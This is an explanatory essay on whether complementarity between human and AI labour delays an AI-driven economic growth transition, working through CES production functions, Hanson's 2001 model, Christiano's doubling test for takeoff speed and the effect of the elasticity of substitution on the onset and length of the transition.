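# Does complementarity between human and AI labour delay an AI-driven growth transition?

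## The question and the economics it needs

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. In rich countries, human labour has long set the pace of growth, because machines and buildings have multiplied but need people to work with them, and the number of people grows slowly. Artificial intelligence (AI) might end that dependence. If AI systems can do the work that people do, the supply of labour can grow as fast as computers and software improve.

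Suppose AI systems do a very small part of all work today, and the amount they can do doubles every year. How long would it take to move from ordinary growth to growth driven by AI? The answer may depend on whether people stay better than AI at some things, so that the two are not interchangeable.

AI is growing fast enough for the question to matter. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing reached $219 billion in 2025, up 142 percent in a year, and that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025. Yet they find that the effects on the rest of the economy barely show up in the growth statistics. The 2,000 percent figure deserves some caution because it rests largely on the falling price of a fixed score on AI benchmarks, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that better scores may not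 turn into economic value at the same rate.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson modelled growth with machines that assist people and machines that can also replace them. When machines only assist people, world output in the model grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can also replace people, output grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. When Hanson let people keep some jobs that only a human can do, for instance because customers attach status to being served by one, the doubling time rose to 27 months. Keeping these jobs cut the fast growth rate by about a third, but the economy still grew several times faster than before machines could replace people. The model compares steady states before and after the change, so it doesn't show how many years the transition takes.

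### Output and the production function

Output is the quantity of final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Statisticians measure it as real gross domestic product (GDP), which adjusts for price changes. The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. For small rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the growth rate, so an economy growing at 2 percent doubles in about 35 years.

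A production function is a formula for how much output given quantities of inputs produce. With capital K (machines, buildings, equipment) and labour L, economists write Y = F(K, L). They usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. The function can also be used to calculate wages. In a competitive market, an employer pays each input its marginal product, the output that one more unit adds, because a rival would hire away anyone who earned less.

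### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how much buyers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) defines σ so that if one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, buyers raise its relative quantity by σ percent.

Petrol from two neighbouring filling stations is interchangeable, so drivers all go to the cheaper one and σ is infinite. Factory-made and handmade goods are imperfect substitutes, with σ above 1 but finite, because a handmade chair does much the same job as a factory chair but some buyers still want the handmade one. Bicycle frames and wheels are gross complements, with σ below 1. They are the extreme case, σ = 0, because a third wheel adds nothing to a bicycle, however cheap wheels are.

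The value 1 matters because it separates cases where an input's share of spending rises as the input becomes abundant from cases where it falls. As factories produced more goods after the Industrial Revolution, people spent a larger share of their income on them. But food and other goods are poor substitutes, so people spent a large share of their income on food when it was scarce and a smaller share once it was plentiful. The same logic determines whether abundant AI labour comes to account for most of the economy's wage bill or becomes a cheap input that accounts for little of it.

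Formulas use the substitution parameter ρ (rho) in place of σ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. It equals 1 for interchangeable inputs, lies between 0 and 1 for imperfect substitutes, and is negative for gross complements. A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") combines two inputs with the same ρ at all quantities. For human and AI labour it reads

L = (H^ρ + M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

H is the number of human workers. M is AI labour, measured as the number of human workers who would produce the same output. L is the effective labour that the two supply together. The exponent ρ sets how easily one can substitute for the other, and the outer power 1/ρ ensures that doubling both inputs doubles L. At ρ = 1 the formula becomes L = H + M. It is undefined at ρ = 0, where economists instead use the Cobb–Douglas form L = H^(1−a) × M^a, in which a is a fixed share between 0 and 1. Many writers also put weights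 on the two terms, which doesn't change the elasticity.

If both inputs earn their marginal products, AI's share of labour's contribution to output is M^ρ / (H^ρ + M^ρ). The table holds human labour (H) at 100 workers and raises AI labour (M) from the equivalent of 100 workers to 10,000.

| Case | σ | ρ | Effective labour, M = 100 | Effective labour, M = 10,000 | AI's share, M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
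| Interchangeable | infinite | 1 | 200 | 10,100 | 99% |
| Imperfect substitutes | 2 | 0.5 | 400 | 12,100 | 91% |
| Gross complements | 0.5 | −1 | 50 | 99 | 1% |

The table is best read along the rows, since the levels depend partly on the choice of units. A hundredfold rise in AI labour multiplies effective labour by about 50 when people and AI are interchangeable, by about 30 when they are imperfect substitutes with σ = 2, and by about 2 when they are gross complements with σ = 0.5. In the last case, with 100 people, effective labour cannot exceed 100 however much AI labour is added.

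Something like that ceiling explains why human labour now determines how fast the economy grows. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a later version of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today at no more than 1. More machines alone therefore cannot sustain growth, so rich countries have had to keep making each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

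### Three meanings of "complement"

Writers on AI and growth often say that people and AI are complements, and they do not all mean the same thing.

In its weakest sense, complementarity covers any finite σ. Two inputs that are not perfectly interchangeable produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone. In the table, 100 people and the AI equivalent of 100 people yield 400 units of effective labour at σ = 2, where each group alone would yield 100. But neither group is essential, so output would continue if all the people stopped work.

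"Gross complements" is a much stronger claim. It means that σ is below 1, so each input is essential and the scarcer one limits output. The ceiling on growth requires this stronger claim, but showing that people and AI have different strengths establishes only the weak one.

Other writers use "complementarity" to mean that more AI raises the human wage. Whether it does depends on σ and on the other inputs to production. In their 2023 version, Trammell and Korinek take the simplest case, in which machines and people are the only two inputs and returns to scale are constant, and show that a larger stock of machines raises wages at any finite σ. They compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as natives leave wages unchanged once the capital to equip them has accumulated, but a different mix makes trade between the two groups worthwhile and raises natives' total wages,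 even if some occupations lose.

The result weakens when there is a third input in limited supply, because people and AI then compete for it. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, multiplies a CES combination of human labour and AI by physical capital, which earns a fixed share α of income. If physical capital and the hours people work are held constant, more AI pushes the wage up by raising output per worker and pushes it down by shrinking labour's share of that output. The first effect is larger only if σ is below 1/α, which is about 3.03 when α is 0.33.

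In Wabenga Yango's main case, where σ = 2, a 10 percent increase in the stock of AI raises output by 1.38 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, while labour's share of income falls by about 1 percent. People and AI are therefore substitutes in the sense that σ exceeds 1, but complements in the sense that more AI raises the wage.

DeCanio (2016), in *Robots and humans*, found a threshold lower than 3.03. The paper fitted statistical distributions to data on US productivity, a method that does not require an explicit measure of capital, and found that the spread of AI lowers wages if σ between human and robotic labour exceeds about 1.9. The threshold is even lower in manufacturing. At an elasticity of 2, wages therefore rise in Wabenga Yango's model but fall in DeCanio's. Readers can thus infer little about σ from a claim about wages, and even less about the speed of growth.

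### Onset, midpoint, length and final growth rate

"Delay" also needs a careful definition. The transition is the passage from growth set mainly by human labour to growth set mainly by AI. Its onset is the date when AI's share of labour's contribution to output passes 10 percent, and its midpoint is when that share passes 50 percent. Its length is the number of years the share takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The final growth rate is output's growth rate after the transition.

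A transition's onset, midpoint, length and final growth rate can change separately. In an imaginary economy, AI's share passes 10 percent in year 10 (the onset), 50 percent in year 12 (the midpoint) and 90 percent in year 14, after which output grows by 30 percent a year. If a chip shortage holds AI back for three years at the start, the onset and midpoint both come three years later, but the transition still lasts four years and ends in the same growth. If AI instead spreads more gradually, with the onset in year 8 and the 90 percent mark in year 16, the transition starts earlier and takes twice as long, but the midpoint stays the same. If AI improves more slowly from year 14 onwards, final growth might drop to 15 percent, with every date unchanged.

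The definitions work well when AI's share rises as AI becomes abundant, which requires σ above 1. If human and AI labour are gross complements (σ below 1), the share falls, as in the last row of the table. A transition then requires AI to take over tasks that only people could do before, because more AI labour alone never produces one.

The answer also depends on how fast AI labour grows, and growth models differ on what determines that speed. Exogenous progress arrives at a rate fixed in advance. In Hanson's main model, for example, the price of computers halves every two years regardless of research spending. Progress driven by research and development (R&D) speeds up or slows down with the researchers, computing power and money that go into it.

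### Christiano's test and the trouble with GDP

AI researchers call such a transition "takeoff", and for years they argued about whether it would be slow or fast without agreeing on what those words meant. In February 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. A slow takeoff therefore includes a period of growth that is extraordinary by past standards but well short of the final rate. In the passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate, Christiano describes fast takeoff as growth that jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent.

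AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of past world output. The only apparent failures of the test fall between 10,000 and 3,000 BC, around and after the beginning of agriculture. Between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, for example, output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow by this test. Estimates for prehistory are sparse, so the early exceptions are uncertain, but the more recent record is consistent with gradual acceleration.

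Christiano's test depends on the length of the transition and the final growth rate, and hardly at all on when the transition happens. In Hanson's fast regime output doubles every 18 months, so a one-year doubling never occurs and the test cannot be applied. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that steady progress in AI can also fail the test. It splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. In an invented example, the AI part starts at 1 percent of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. Total output rises by 12 percent in the first year, 83 percent in the second and about 440 percent in the third. The first one-year doubling begins early in the second year, when output is only about a quarter above its level four years before, so the test fails even though the AI part has grown at a constant rate.

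A deeper objection is that GDP may not measure what matters about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, told Christiano that he expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. If he is right, there will be no warning in the growth statistics. Even if he is wrong, an AI system could acquire dangerous abilities before businesses use it widely.

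Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, doubts that GDP tracks prosperity. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by what people spend on each. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1 percent a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their income on music, and measured growth falls towards 1 percent. Yet people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they also have music. Trammell concludes that even self-replicating robots could bring an explosion of prosperity without an explosion of GDP, or the reverse.

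The example proves that the two can diverge. How far they would diverge in practice depends on which new goods appear and how quickly their production grows, and Trammell does not assign probabilities to those outcomes. Most growth models have only one good, which avoids the problem because output is well defined within the model. The problem returns when someone reads a growth rate from such a model as a forecast of published GDP.

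## The transition when humans and AIs are interchangeable

The simplest model of the transition has a single input, labour, and treats people and AI systems as perfect substitutes. Total output is then a sum:

output = human output + AI output

Suppose human output grows by 3 percent a year, roughly the pace of the world economy, and AI output doubles every year. The doubling includes all growth in AI labour, whether from more chips or better software. Suppose also that nothing else limits output and that AI does not change how much people produce.

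### An S-curve

Total output grows at the average of the human and AI growth rates, weighted by each side's share of output at the start of the year. If AI produces 10 of every 100 units, human output grows 3 percent a year and AI output doubles, then the human 90 units become 92.7 and AI's 10 become 20. Total output therefore grows 12.7 percent (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 100).

The weights change as AI output gains on human output. The ratio of AI output to human output rises by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94, every year. AI's share of total output after t years is therefore

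share = 1 / (1 + R × (1.03/2)^t)

where R is human output divided by AI output at the start. This formula traces an S-curve. The share nearly doubles each year while it is small, climbs fastest around 50 percent, and then levels off because it cannot pass 100 percent. The table follows an economy in which AI starts at a thousandth of human output.

| Year | AI output ÷ human output | AI's share of output | Growth over the next year |
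|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 5% | 8% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 43% | 45% |
| 12 | 2.9 | 74% | 75% |
| 14 | 10.8 | 92% | 92% |
| 16 | 40.8 | 98% | 98% |

At the onset, when AI's share is 10 percent, AI output is one-ninth of human output. When the share reaches 90 percent, AI output is nine times human output. The ratio must rise 81-fold, which at 1.94-fold a year takes ln 81 / ln 1.94, or about 6.6 years. The starting level of AI output affects when the transition happens but not how long it lasts. In the table's economy, the onset comes after 7.1 years, the midpoint after 10.4 and the 90 percent mark after 13.7. If AI had started ten times smaller, each of these dates would come about 3.5 years later, because that is how long the ratio takes to rise tenfold. Growth would still approach 100 percent a year for as long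 as the doubling continued.

Misjudging AI's growth rate distorts a forecast more than misjudging its present size. If AI output grew by 30 percent a year instead of 100 percent, the same economy would reach the midpoint of its transition after about 30 years, the transition would last 19 years, and growth would level off at 30 percent. If AI output tripled every year, the transition would last 4.1 years.

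Growth statistics give little early warning. If AI doubles every year, total growth passes 3.5 percent about eight years before the midpoint, and an economist could easily mistake the extra half point for a good year. Growth passes 5 percent just under six years before the midpoint and 10 percent just under four years before. The model therefore predicts a long period in which AI grows very fast and the economy hardly changes, so such a period is no evidence that the transition will be slow.

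Whether 6.6 years counts as fast depends on the definition. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories from the book *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The baseline transition is moderate by that standard. Another definition is based on growth. According to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks of transformative AI as software that speeds up world economic growth tenfold, if people use it wherever it is profitable. Raising 3 percent growth tenfold gives 30 percent, which the baseline economy reaches about a year and a half before the midpoint, when AI's share is 28 percent. The baseline economy never reaches a more demanding milestone that the same essay mentions and rejects, the first year in which world GDP doubles.

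### When output first doubles in a year

If AI output exactly doubles every year, total output grows by slightly less than 100 percent a year, because human output grows more slowly. Christiano's test is whether total output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Here it never doubles in one year, so there is no one-year doubling to compare against. It first completes a four-year doubling about two months before the midpoint.

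The test can classify the takeoff once AI output grows a little faster. In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano works through a case in which AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output equals human output, because over the next year AI output rises from 100 to 300 percent of the human level and the total rises from 200 to 400 percent. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to the human level, which nearly doubles the total, and growth in human output completes the doubling. The takeoff therefore only just counts as slow. Christiano calls this the "perfect complements" model, which must be a slip, since adding the two outputs assumes perfect substitutes.

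The same reasoning works for other growth rates. Let AI output grow g-fold a year, and let x be AI output divided by human output when the first one-year doubling begins. Over that year human output rises from 1 to 1.03 and AI output from x to gx, and the total must double:

1.03 + gx = 2(1 + x), so x = 0.97 / (g − 2)

The faster AI grows, the smaller it is when output first doubles in a year, and the less it has contributed to growth in the years before.

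| AI output grows each year | Length of transition | AI output ÷ human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Rise in total output over the four years before | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | never begins | – | no verdict |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 1.94 | 213% | slow |
| 3-fold | 4.1 years | 0.97 | 119% | slow |
| 5-fold | 2.8 years | 0.32 | 49% | fast |
| 10-fold | 1.9 years | 0.12 | 26% | fast |

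When AI output grows fivefold, AI is responsible for most of the 49 percent rise in total output, which would still rise by about a third if human output did not grow. When AI output triples, human growth determines whether the takeoff counts as fast. If human output did not grow, total output would rise by 97.5 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling, just short of doubling, and the takeoff would narrowly count as fast. Because human output does grow, the first four-year doubling is complete about two months before the first one-year doubling begins.

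The dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff is about 3.2-fold growth a year. At that rate, AI output is about 80 percent of human output when the first one-year doubling begins. The economy does not change abruptly at this line, so takeoffs at 3.1-fold and 3.3-fold growth would look almost the same to people living through them.

The result also depends on the time scale. In a second form of Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over eight years before the first two-year doubling begins. If AI output doubles exactly every year, that two-year doubling begins when AI output is 47 percent of human output. Total output has then risen by only 86 percent over the previous eight years, so the takeoff counts as fast, whereas the first form of the test does not classify this economy as either fast or slow. In the second form, the threshold between slow and fast is AI output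 growing about 1.9-fold a year.

### How fast AI output is growing

To place the real economy in the table, we need a growth rate for AI output measured in the same units as human output, namely its value to buyers. In the reply, Christiano guessed that revenue from general AI systems was then in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold a year, a range that includes the dividing line. He also thought the systems' economic output was growing more than threefold a year.

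Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for 2025 fall on both sides of the threshold. US spending on AI computing grew 2.4-fold, while their quality-adjusted measure of AI output grew more than 21-fold. If the output figure were right, the transition would last well under two years. But that figure rests largely on benchmark prices, so spending is a better guide to value. Spending is still an imperfect guide, because firms also spend in anticipation of future demand and some users get far more from AI than they pay for it. Investors cannot keep increasing spending 2.4-fold a year once it is a large part of the economy.

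*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff, by the four-year and one-year test, as about one in three. In the reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano raises it from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, but assigns almost all of that to worlds close to the dividing line and less than 10 percent to a much more abrupt jump. Outcomes on either side of the line differ little, so the higher probability reflects a small change of view.

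Christiano also says that a slow takeoff is very likely if revenue from general AI reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms the economy. World output is about $100 trillion, so this threshold is lower than the 80 percent of human output that the simple sum requires. It is lower partly because Christiano expects complementarity, slow-growing capital and other frictions to make the real transition slower than the sum implies.

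The calculation also assumes that AI output rises without sudden jumps. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* graphs a "slow" takeoff with this property, but says it is hard to draw a plausible path on which AI shows up in GDP well before it becomes superintelligent. Christiano replies that it is easy to list trillions of dollars' worth of uses for weaker systems, and that extrapolating current growth for five to ten years gives a similar total. If AI systems were useless for most work until a late breakthrough, AI output could jump from a small share to a large one in months, and the S-curve would no longer describe the transition.

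### Hanson's model with falling computer prices

The baseline takes the growth of AI output as given. Hanson's 2001 model explains it with the price of computers, which falls at a fixed rate while firms decide how many machines to buy. Output depends on four things:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × C^γ, with L = H + M

A is the general level of technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and education, and C is the stock of ordinary computers, which help people do their jobs. L is labour, the sum of human labour H and machine labour M. (Hanson uses M for ordinary computers and U for machine labour.) Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1 percent. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02.

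A firm buys machine labour when a machine costs less per year than the worker it would replace. If the machine's price is P, the yearly cost of owning it is

P × (interest rate + rate at which the price falls)

The annual cost of owning a machine includes the fall in its price as well as interest, because a buyer who waits a year gets the same machine for less. When prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, owning a $100,000 machine therefore costs about $40,000 a year. If a worker who does the same job earns $40,000, firms start to buy machines when the price falls to about $100,000.

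When prices fall faster, firms wait for a lower price before buying, but the price also reaches that level sooner. If prices halve every year, the yearly cost of ownership rises to 74 percent of the purchase price, so firms wait until the price falls to about $54,000. If a machine that can do one person's work starts at $10 million and wages stay constant, firms begin to buy after 13 years if prices halve every two years and after seven and a half years if they halve every year.

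In Hanson's model, the transition starts when machines that can replace workers become cheap enough to use, which may be years after they are invented. Once firms buy these machines, competition keeps the human wage equal to the yearly cost of a machine, so wages fall as fast as computer prices. People's incomes can still rise quickly if they own a constant share of the capital.

Hanson derives the growth rate before and after this point. Here, a is the growth rate of general technology, h is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall.

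Before: growth = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

After: growth = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

With a at 1 percent, h at 1.5 percent and p at 35 percent, growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent. Two changes in the formula account for this tenfold rise. In the numerator, the exponent on labour now multiplies the fast rate at which computer prices fall instead of the slow growth rate of the human population, which makes the numerator five times larger. The denominator falls from 0.48 to 0.23 because output can now buy labour in the form of machines, which raise output again. This feedback roughly doubles the growth rate.

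The right-hand column below shows the results of the same formulas if computer prices halve every year, just as AI output doubles every year in the baseline. The growth rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 45 percent means growth of 57 percent over a year, and a rate of 86 percent means growth of 136 percent.

| | Prices halve every two years | Prices halve every year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before machine labour | 4.3% | 5.8% |
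| Doubling time before | 16 years | 12 years |
| Growth after | 45% | 86% |
| Doubling time after | 18 months | 10 months |

The faster decline in computer prices also raises growth before the transition, from 4.3 to 5.8 percent. If general technology grows slowly enough to bring pre-transition growth back to 4.3 percent, growth after the transition only falls from 86 to 83 percent, because almost all growth comes from cheaper computers once machines do the work.

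In Hanson's model, firms spend more on machines as the economy grows, so when the price of machine labour halves each year, its quantity more than doubles. In the right-hand column, machine labour grows nearly fivefold a year, but output grows only 2.4-fold, because the exponent on machines is small and capital has to grow along with them. In the additive baseline, output eventually grows as fast as AI labour.

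The final growth rate is very sensitive to the exponents. Hanson's add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. When Hanson raises them by a fifth, and lowers the growth of general technology to keep the growth rate before the transition about the same, the economy doubles in less than six months after the transition instead of 18. Most growth models assume constant returns, which means the exponents add up to 1. In that case the denominator in the second formula would be zero and growth would accelerate without limit. Hanson chose diminishing returns partly to get conservative estimates, so 45 percent is towards the low end of what this kind of model predicts for a given fall in computer prices.

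Hanson makes two other assumptions that affect how long the transition takes. Firms can produce machines and capital instantly, and the interest rate is constant while growth is steady. To sustain growth of 45 percent a year, however, the economy must invest enough for its capital to grow at the same rate and its computers even faster. In Hanson's equations, this is possible only if the interest rate is above about 33 percent, because at lower rates firms would want so much capital that the required investment would exceed total output. Before the transition, an interest rate of 5 or 10 percent is enough. The rate must therefore climb steeply during the transition, which makes machines more expensive to own and slows their purchase. The two growth formulas describe the economy before and after that climb, so growth need not jump suddenly from 4.3 to 45 percent. In Hanson's version with many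 kinds of job, the takeover is gradual for a separate reason. In a version where technology improves with production experience, growth can accelerate without limit.

Hanson expected readers to find such growth rates implausible, and pointed to an earlier projection of long-run trends in world output. Its median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. World output shows no sign of that so far. The forecast extrapolated past growth, and Hanson warned that it was very uncertain, so its failure is stronger evidence against the date than against the model. In the model, the date depends on when a machine that can do a worker's job becomes cheaper than the worker. Falling hardware prices alone do not determine that if no one yet knows how to build the machine.

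## When humans and AIs are imperfect substitutes

Adding human and AI output together assumes a constant exchange rate between the two. If an AI system can replace ten translators, it must also be able to replace ten nurses or ten plumbers. Actual AI systems are much better at some jobs than at others. An employer with both people and AI therefore gives each the work at which it has the larger relative advantage, and gets more than the two would produce separately. The CES function allows for this:

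output = (H^ρ + M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As before, AI labour M doubles every year and human labour H grows by 3 percent a year, here counting productivity gains as extra workers. The parameter ρ now lies between 0 and 1.

### A longer S-curve

It is easiest to follow AI's share of labour's contribution to output through its odds, meaning AI's share divided by the human share. With the CES function, the odds are

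AI's share ÷ human share = (M/H)^ρ

The growth rate of the odds is therefore ρ times the gap between the growth rates of AI labour and human labour. In continuously compounded terms, doubling every year is growth of 69.3 percent and the human rate is 3.0 percent, so the gap is 66.4 percent. As in the simple sum, the odds must rise 81-fold between the onset and the 90 percent mark, which takes

length = ln 81 / (ρ × 0.664) = 6.6/ρ years

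The transition lasts 9.9 years when σ = 3 (ρ = 2/3) and 13.2 years when σ = 2 (ρ = 1/2), twice as long as with perfect substitutes.

The transition takes longer because AI labour gets cheaper as it becomes more abundant. With perfect substitutes, a unit of AI labour is always worth as much as a unit of human labour, so doubling the quantity of AI labour relative to human labour also doubles its relative total value. With an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2, the same doubling lowers the relative price of AI labour by 29 percent, so its relative total value rises by only 41 percent.

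Complementarity slows the approach to the final growth rate but does not change it. At any moment, output grows at the average of the human and AI growth rates, weighted by their shares, as in the simple sum. AI's share still approaches 100 percent, so growth still approaches 100 percent a year. Five and a half years after the midpoint, the economy grows by 98 percent a year with perfect substitutes and by 85 percent at σ = 2.

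As σ approaches 1, the transition becomes very long. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, says the key question for whether growth will explode is how substitutable information and conventional inputs are. Hanson's post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which σ is 1.25, the labour force is constant and technology makes capital 10 percent more effective every year. Capital's share of income rises slowly and growth accelerates, even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

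The 1/ρ rule explains the slow pace. At σ = 1.25, ρ is 0.2, so a gap of 10 percentage points in growth rates raises the odds by 2 percent a year, and the share would take more than two centuries to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The share rises faster in Nordhaus's model because capital also accumulates, which widens the gap as growth picks up.

### Later or longer

A longer transition could begin earlier, end later, or both. Two forecasters might agree that σ is 2 and that AI labour doubles every year.

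For a forecaster who is confident about the date of parity, when AI systems working alone could produce as much as all people working alone, complementarity doesn't move the midpoint of the transition. AI's share at parity is 50 percent whatever the value of ρ. But complementarity makes the onset earlier and delays the 90 percent mark. AI's share reaches 10 percent when AI labour is 1/81 of human labour, instead of 1/9 with perfect substitutes. If AI labour starts at a thousandth of human labour, the onset comes in year 3.8 instead of year 7.1, and the 90 percent mark in year 17.0 instead of year 13.7.

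The other forecaster starts from AI's share today, say 0.1 percent. The odds then have to rise from a thousandth to 1, at half the speed. The time until each date, including the onset, is therefore multiplied by 1/ρ.

| σ | Length | Onset, parity fixed | Midpoint, parity fixed | Onset, today's share fixed | Midpoint, today's share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 6.6 years | year 7.1 | year 10.4 | year 7.1 | year 10.4 |
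| 3 | 9.9 years | year 5.4 | year 10.4 | year 10.6 | year 15.6 |
| 2 | 13.2 years | year 3.8 | year 10.4 | year 14.2 | year 20.8 |
| 1.5 | 19.9 years | year 0.5 | year 10.4 | year 21.3 | year 31.2 |

Both forecasters use the formula correctly, but they assume different economies. With σ at 2 in both cases, if parity is 10.4 years away, AI already accounts for 3 percent of labour's contribution to output, and the economy is already growing by 5.5 percent a year. If AI's share is only 0.1 percent, AI labour is a millionth of human labour, and parity is nearly 21 years away.

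Economists have met this problem before. Embrey (2019), in *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, gives the example of a goldsmith who spends equal amounts on gold and on skilled labour. With ρ at one-half, the weight on gold in the CES function is 1/11 if the goldsmith measures gold in grams and 100/101 if the goldsmith measures it in tonnes, although gold's true share of spending is one-half in both cases. The weights mean nothing until someone chooses a baseline. The remedy, called normalisation, is to divide each input by its quantity at the baseline, so that the weights equal the shares of spending there. With today as the baseline and s as AI's share today, the function becomes

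output = today's output × [(1 − s) × (H/H today)^ρ + s × (M/M today)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth* (2025) credits Olivier de La Grandville and Rainer Klump with turning normalisation into a method for comparing two economies that differ only in σ. De La Grandville used it in 1989 to prove that growth is faster and easier to sustain when capital and labour substitute more easily. The second forecaster's result is the same kind of comparison, since the two economies start from the same point and the one with the higher σ grows faster.

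But the comparison depends on the baseline. Temple (2012), in *The calibration of CES production functions*, accepts normalisation as a way to fit the function to data but objects to the claim that it isolates the theoretical effect of varying σ. The table supports this objection, because complementarity delays the midpoint when the economies being compared look alike today but not when they reach parity on the same date.

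It is usually better to hold today's share fixed, because company accounts give a rough idea of it, whereas nobody has observed parity. Someone who starts from a technical forecast, such as the year in which AI systems could match the entire human workforce, is holding the date of parity fixed instead. They should expect complementarity to make the onset earlier without delaying the midpoint.

Complementarity gives more warning under either approach. At σ = 2, growth passes 10 percent about seven years before the midpoint, compared with just under four years when humans and AIs are perfect substitutes.

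### The doubling test with imperfect substitutes

If human and AI labour are perfect substitutes and AI labour grows fivefold a year, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, because output rises by only 49 percent in the four years before it first doubles in a single year.

At σ = 2, the first one-year doubling begins when AI labour is 24 percent of human labour, a little earlier than with perfect substitutes. By then, output has risen by 139 percent over four years, so the takeoff is now clearly slow. Growth in human labour contributes little to this result, since output would still rise by 117 percent without it.

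The reason is that complementarity increases how much the economy grows before AI dominates. When AI's share is s, output is (1 − s)^(−1/ρ) times what people would produce without AI. At s = 1/2, output is twice that amount if humans and AI are perfect substitutes and four times that amount if σ = 2. The larger increase is also spread over more years.

| σ | Output at the midpoint, relative to people without AI | Rise in the four years before the first one-year doubling, AI labour growing fivefold | Takeoff | AI labour growth that separates slow from fast |
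|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 2 times | 49% | fast | 3.2-fold |
| 10 | 2.2 times | 57% | fast | 3.5-fold |
| 3 | 2.8 times | 90% | fast | 4.6-fold |
| 2 | 4 times | 139% | slow | 6.6-fold |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 248% | slow | 14-fold |

If AI labour grows fivefold, the takeoff is fast only when σ is above about 2.6. The last column shows how quickly AI labour must grow for a fast takeoff. As σ falls, this required growth rises slowly at first and then steeply. It hardly changes between perfect substitutes and σ = 10, but more than doubles between σ = 2 and σ = 1.5.

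### At σ = 1 and below

When σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, AI's share stays constant however abundant AI labour becomes, because its price falls exactly as fast as its quantity rises. Output therefore grows at a constant weighted average of the human and AI rates. If AI's share is 1 percent, output grows by 3.7 percent a year, and if it is 10 percent, output grows by 10 percent a year. Growth may be fast, but it never speeds up, so no growth transition occurs.

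Trammell and Korinek describe a related case in which machines build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods takes both machines and people, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Consumption can then grow rapidly for ever while workers keep a constant share of income in that sector. They set the case aside because it depends so heavily on this elasticity being exactly 1.

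When σ is below 1, AI's share shrinks as AI labour grows. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI starts with a 10 percent share. Output grows by 8.3 percent in the first year, 5.8 percent in the second and 3.2 percent in the sixth, which is close to the human rate. Later doublings of AI labour add almost nothing. Output can never exceed (1 − s)^(1/ρ) times what it would be if AI labour only kept pace with human labour, where s is AI's initial share. In this example the limit is 1/0.9, a gain of 11 percent.

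*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) models human labour and the labour of artificial general intelligence as separate inputs. It concludes that if σ is below 1, AI raises productivity without displacing workers and growth is inclusive. Workers do keep nearly all of the income in such an economy, but they keep it because additional AI no longer makes much difference to output, and growth soon returns to its earlier rate.

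Complementarity between inputs other than people and AI can create the same ceiling. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, which covers work that people can do remotely. They assume that the two sectors are gross complements, so expanding one is of limited use without expanding the other. In one simulation, where AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise while AI takes over the intelligence sector and level off some time after it has replaced every worker there. Because physical production is the limit in this model, the ceiling remains even when AI does all the intelligence work.

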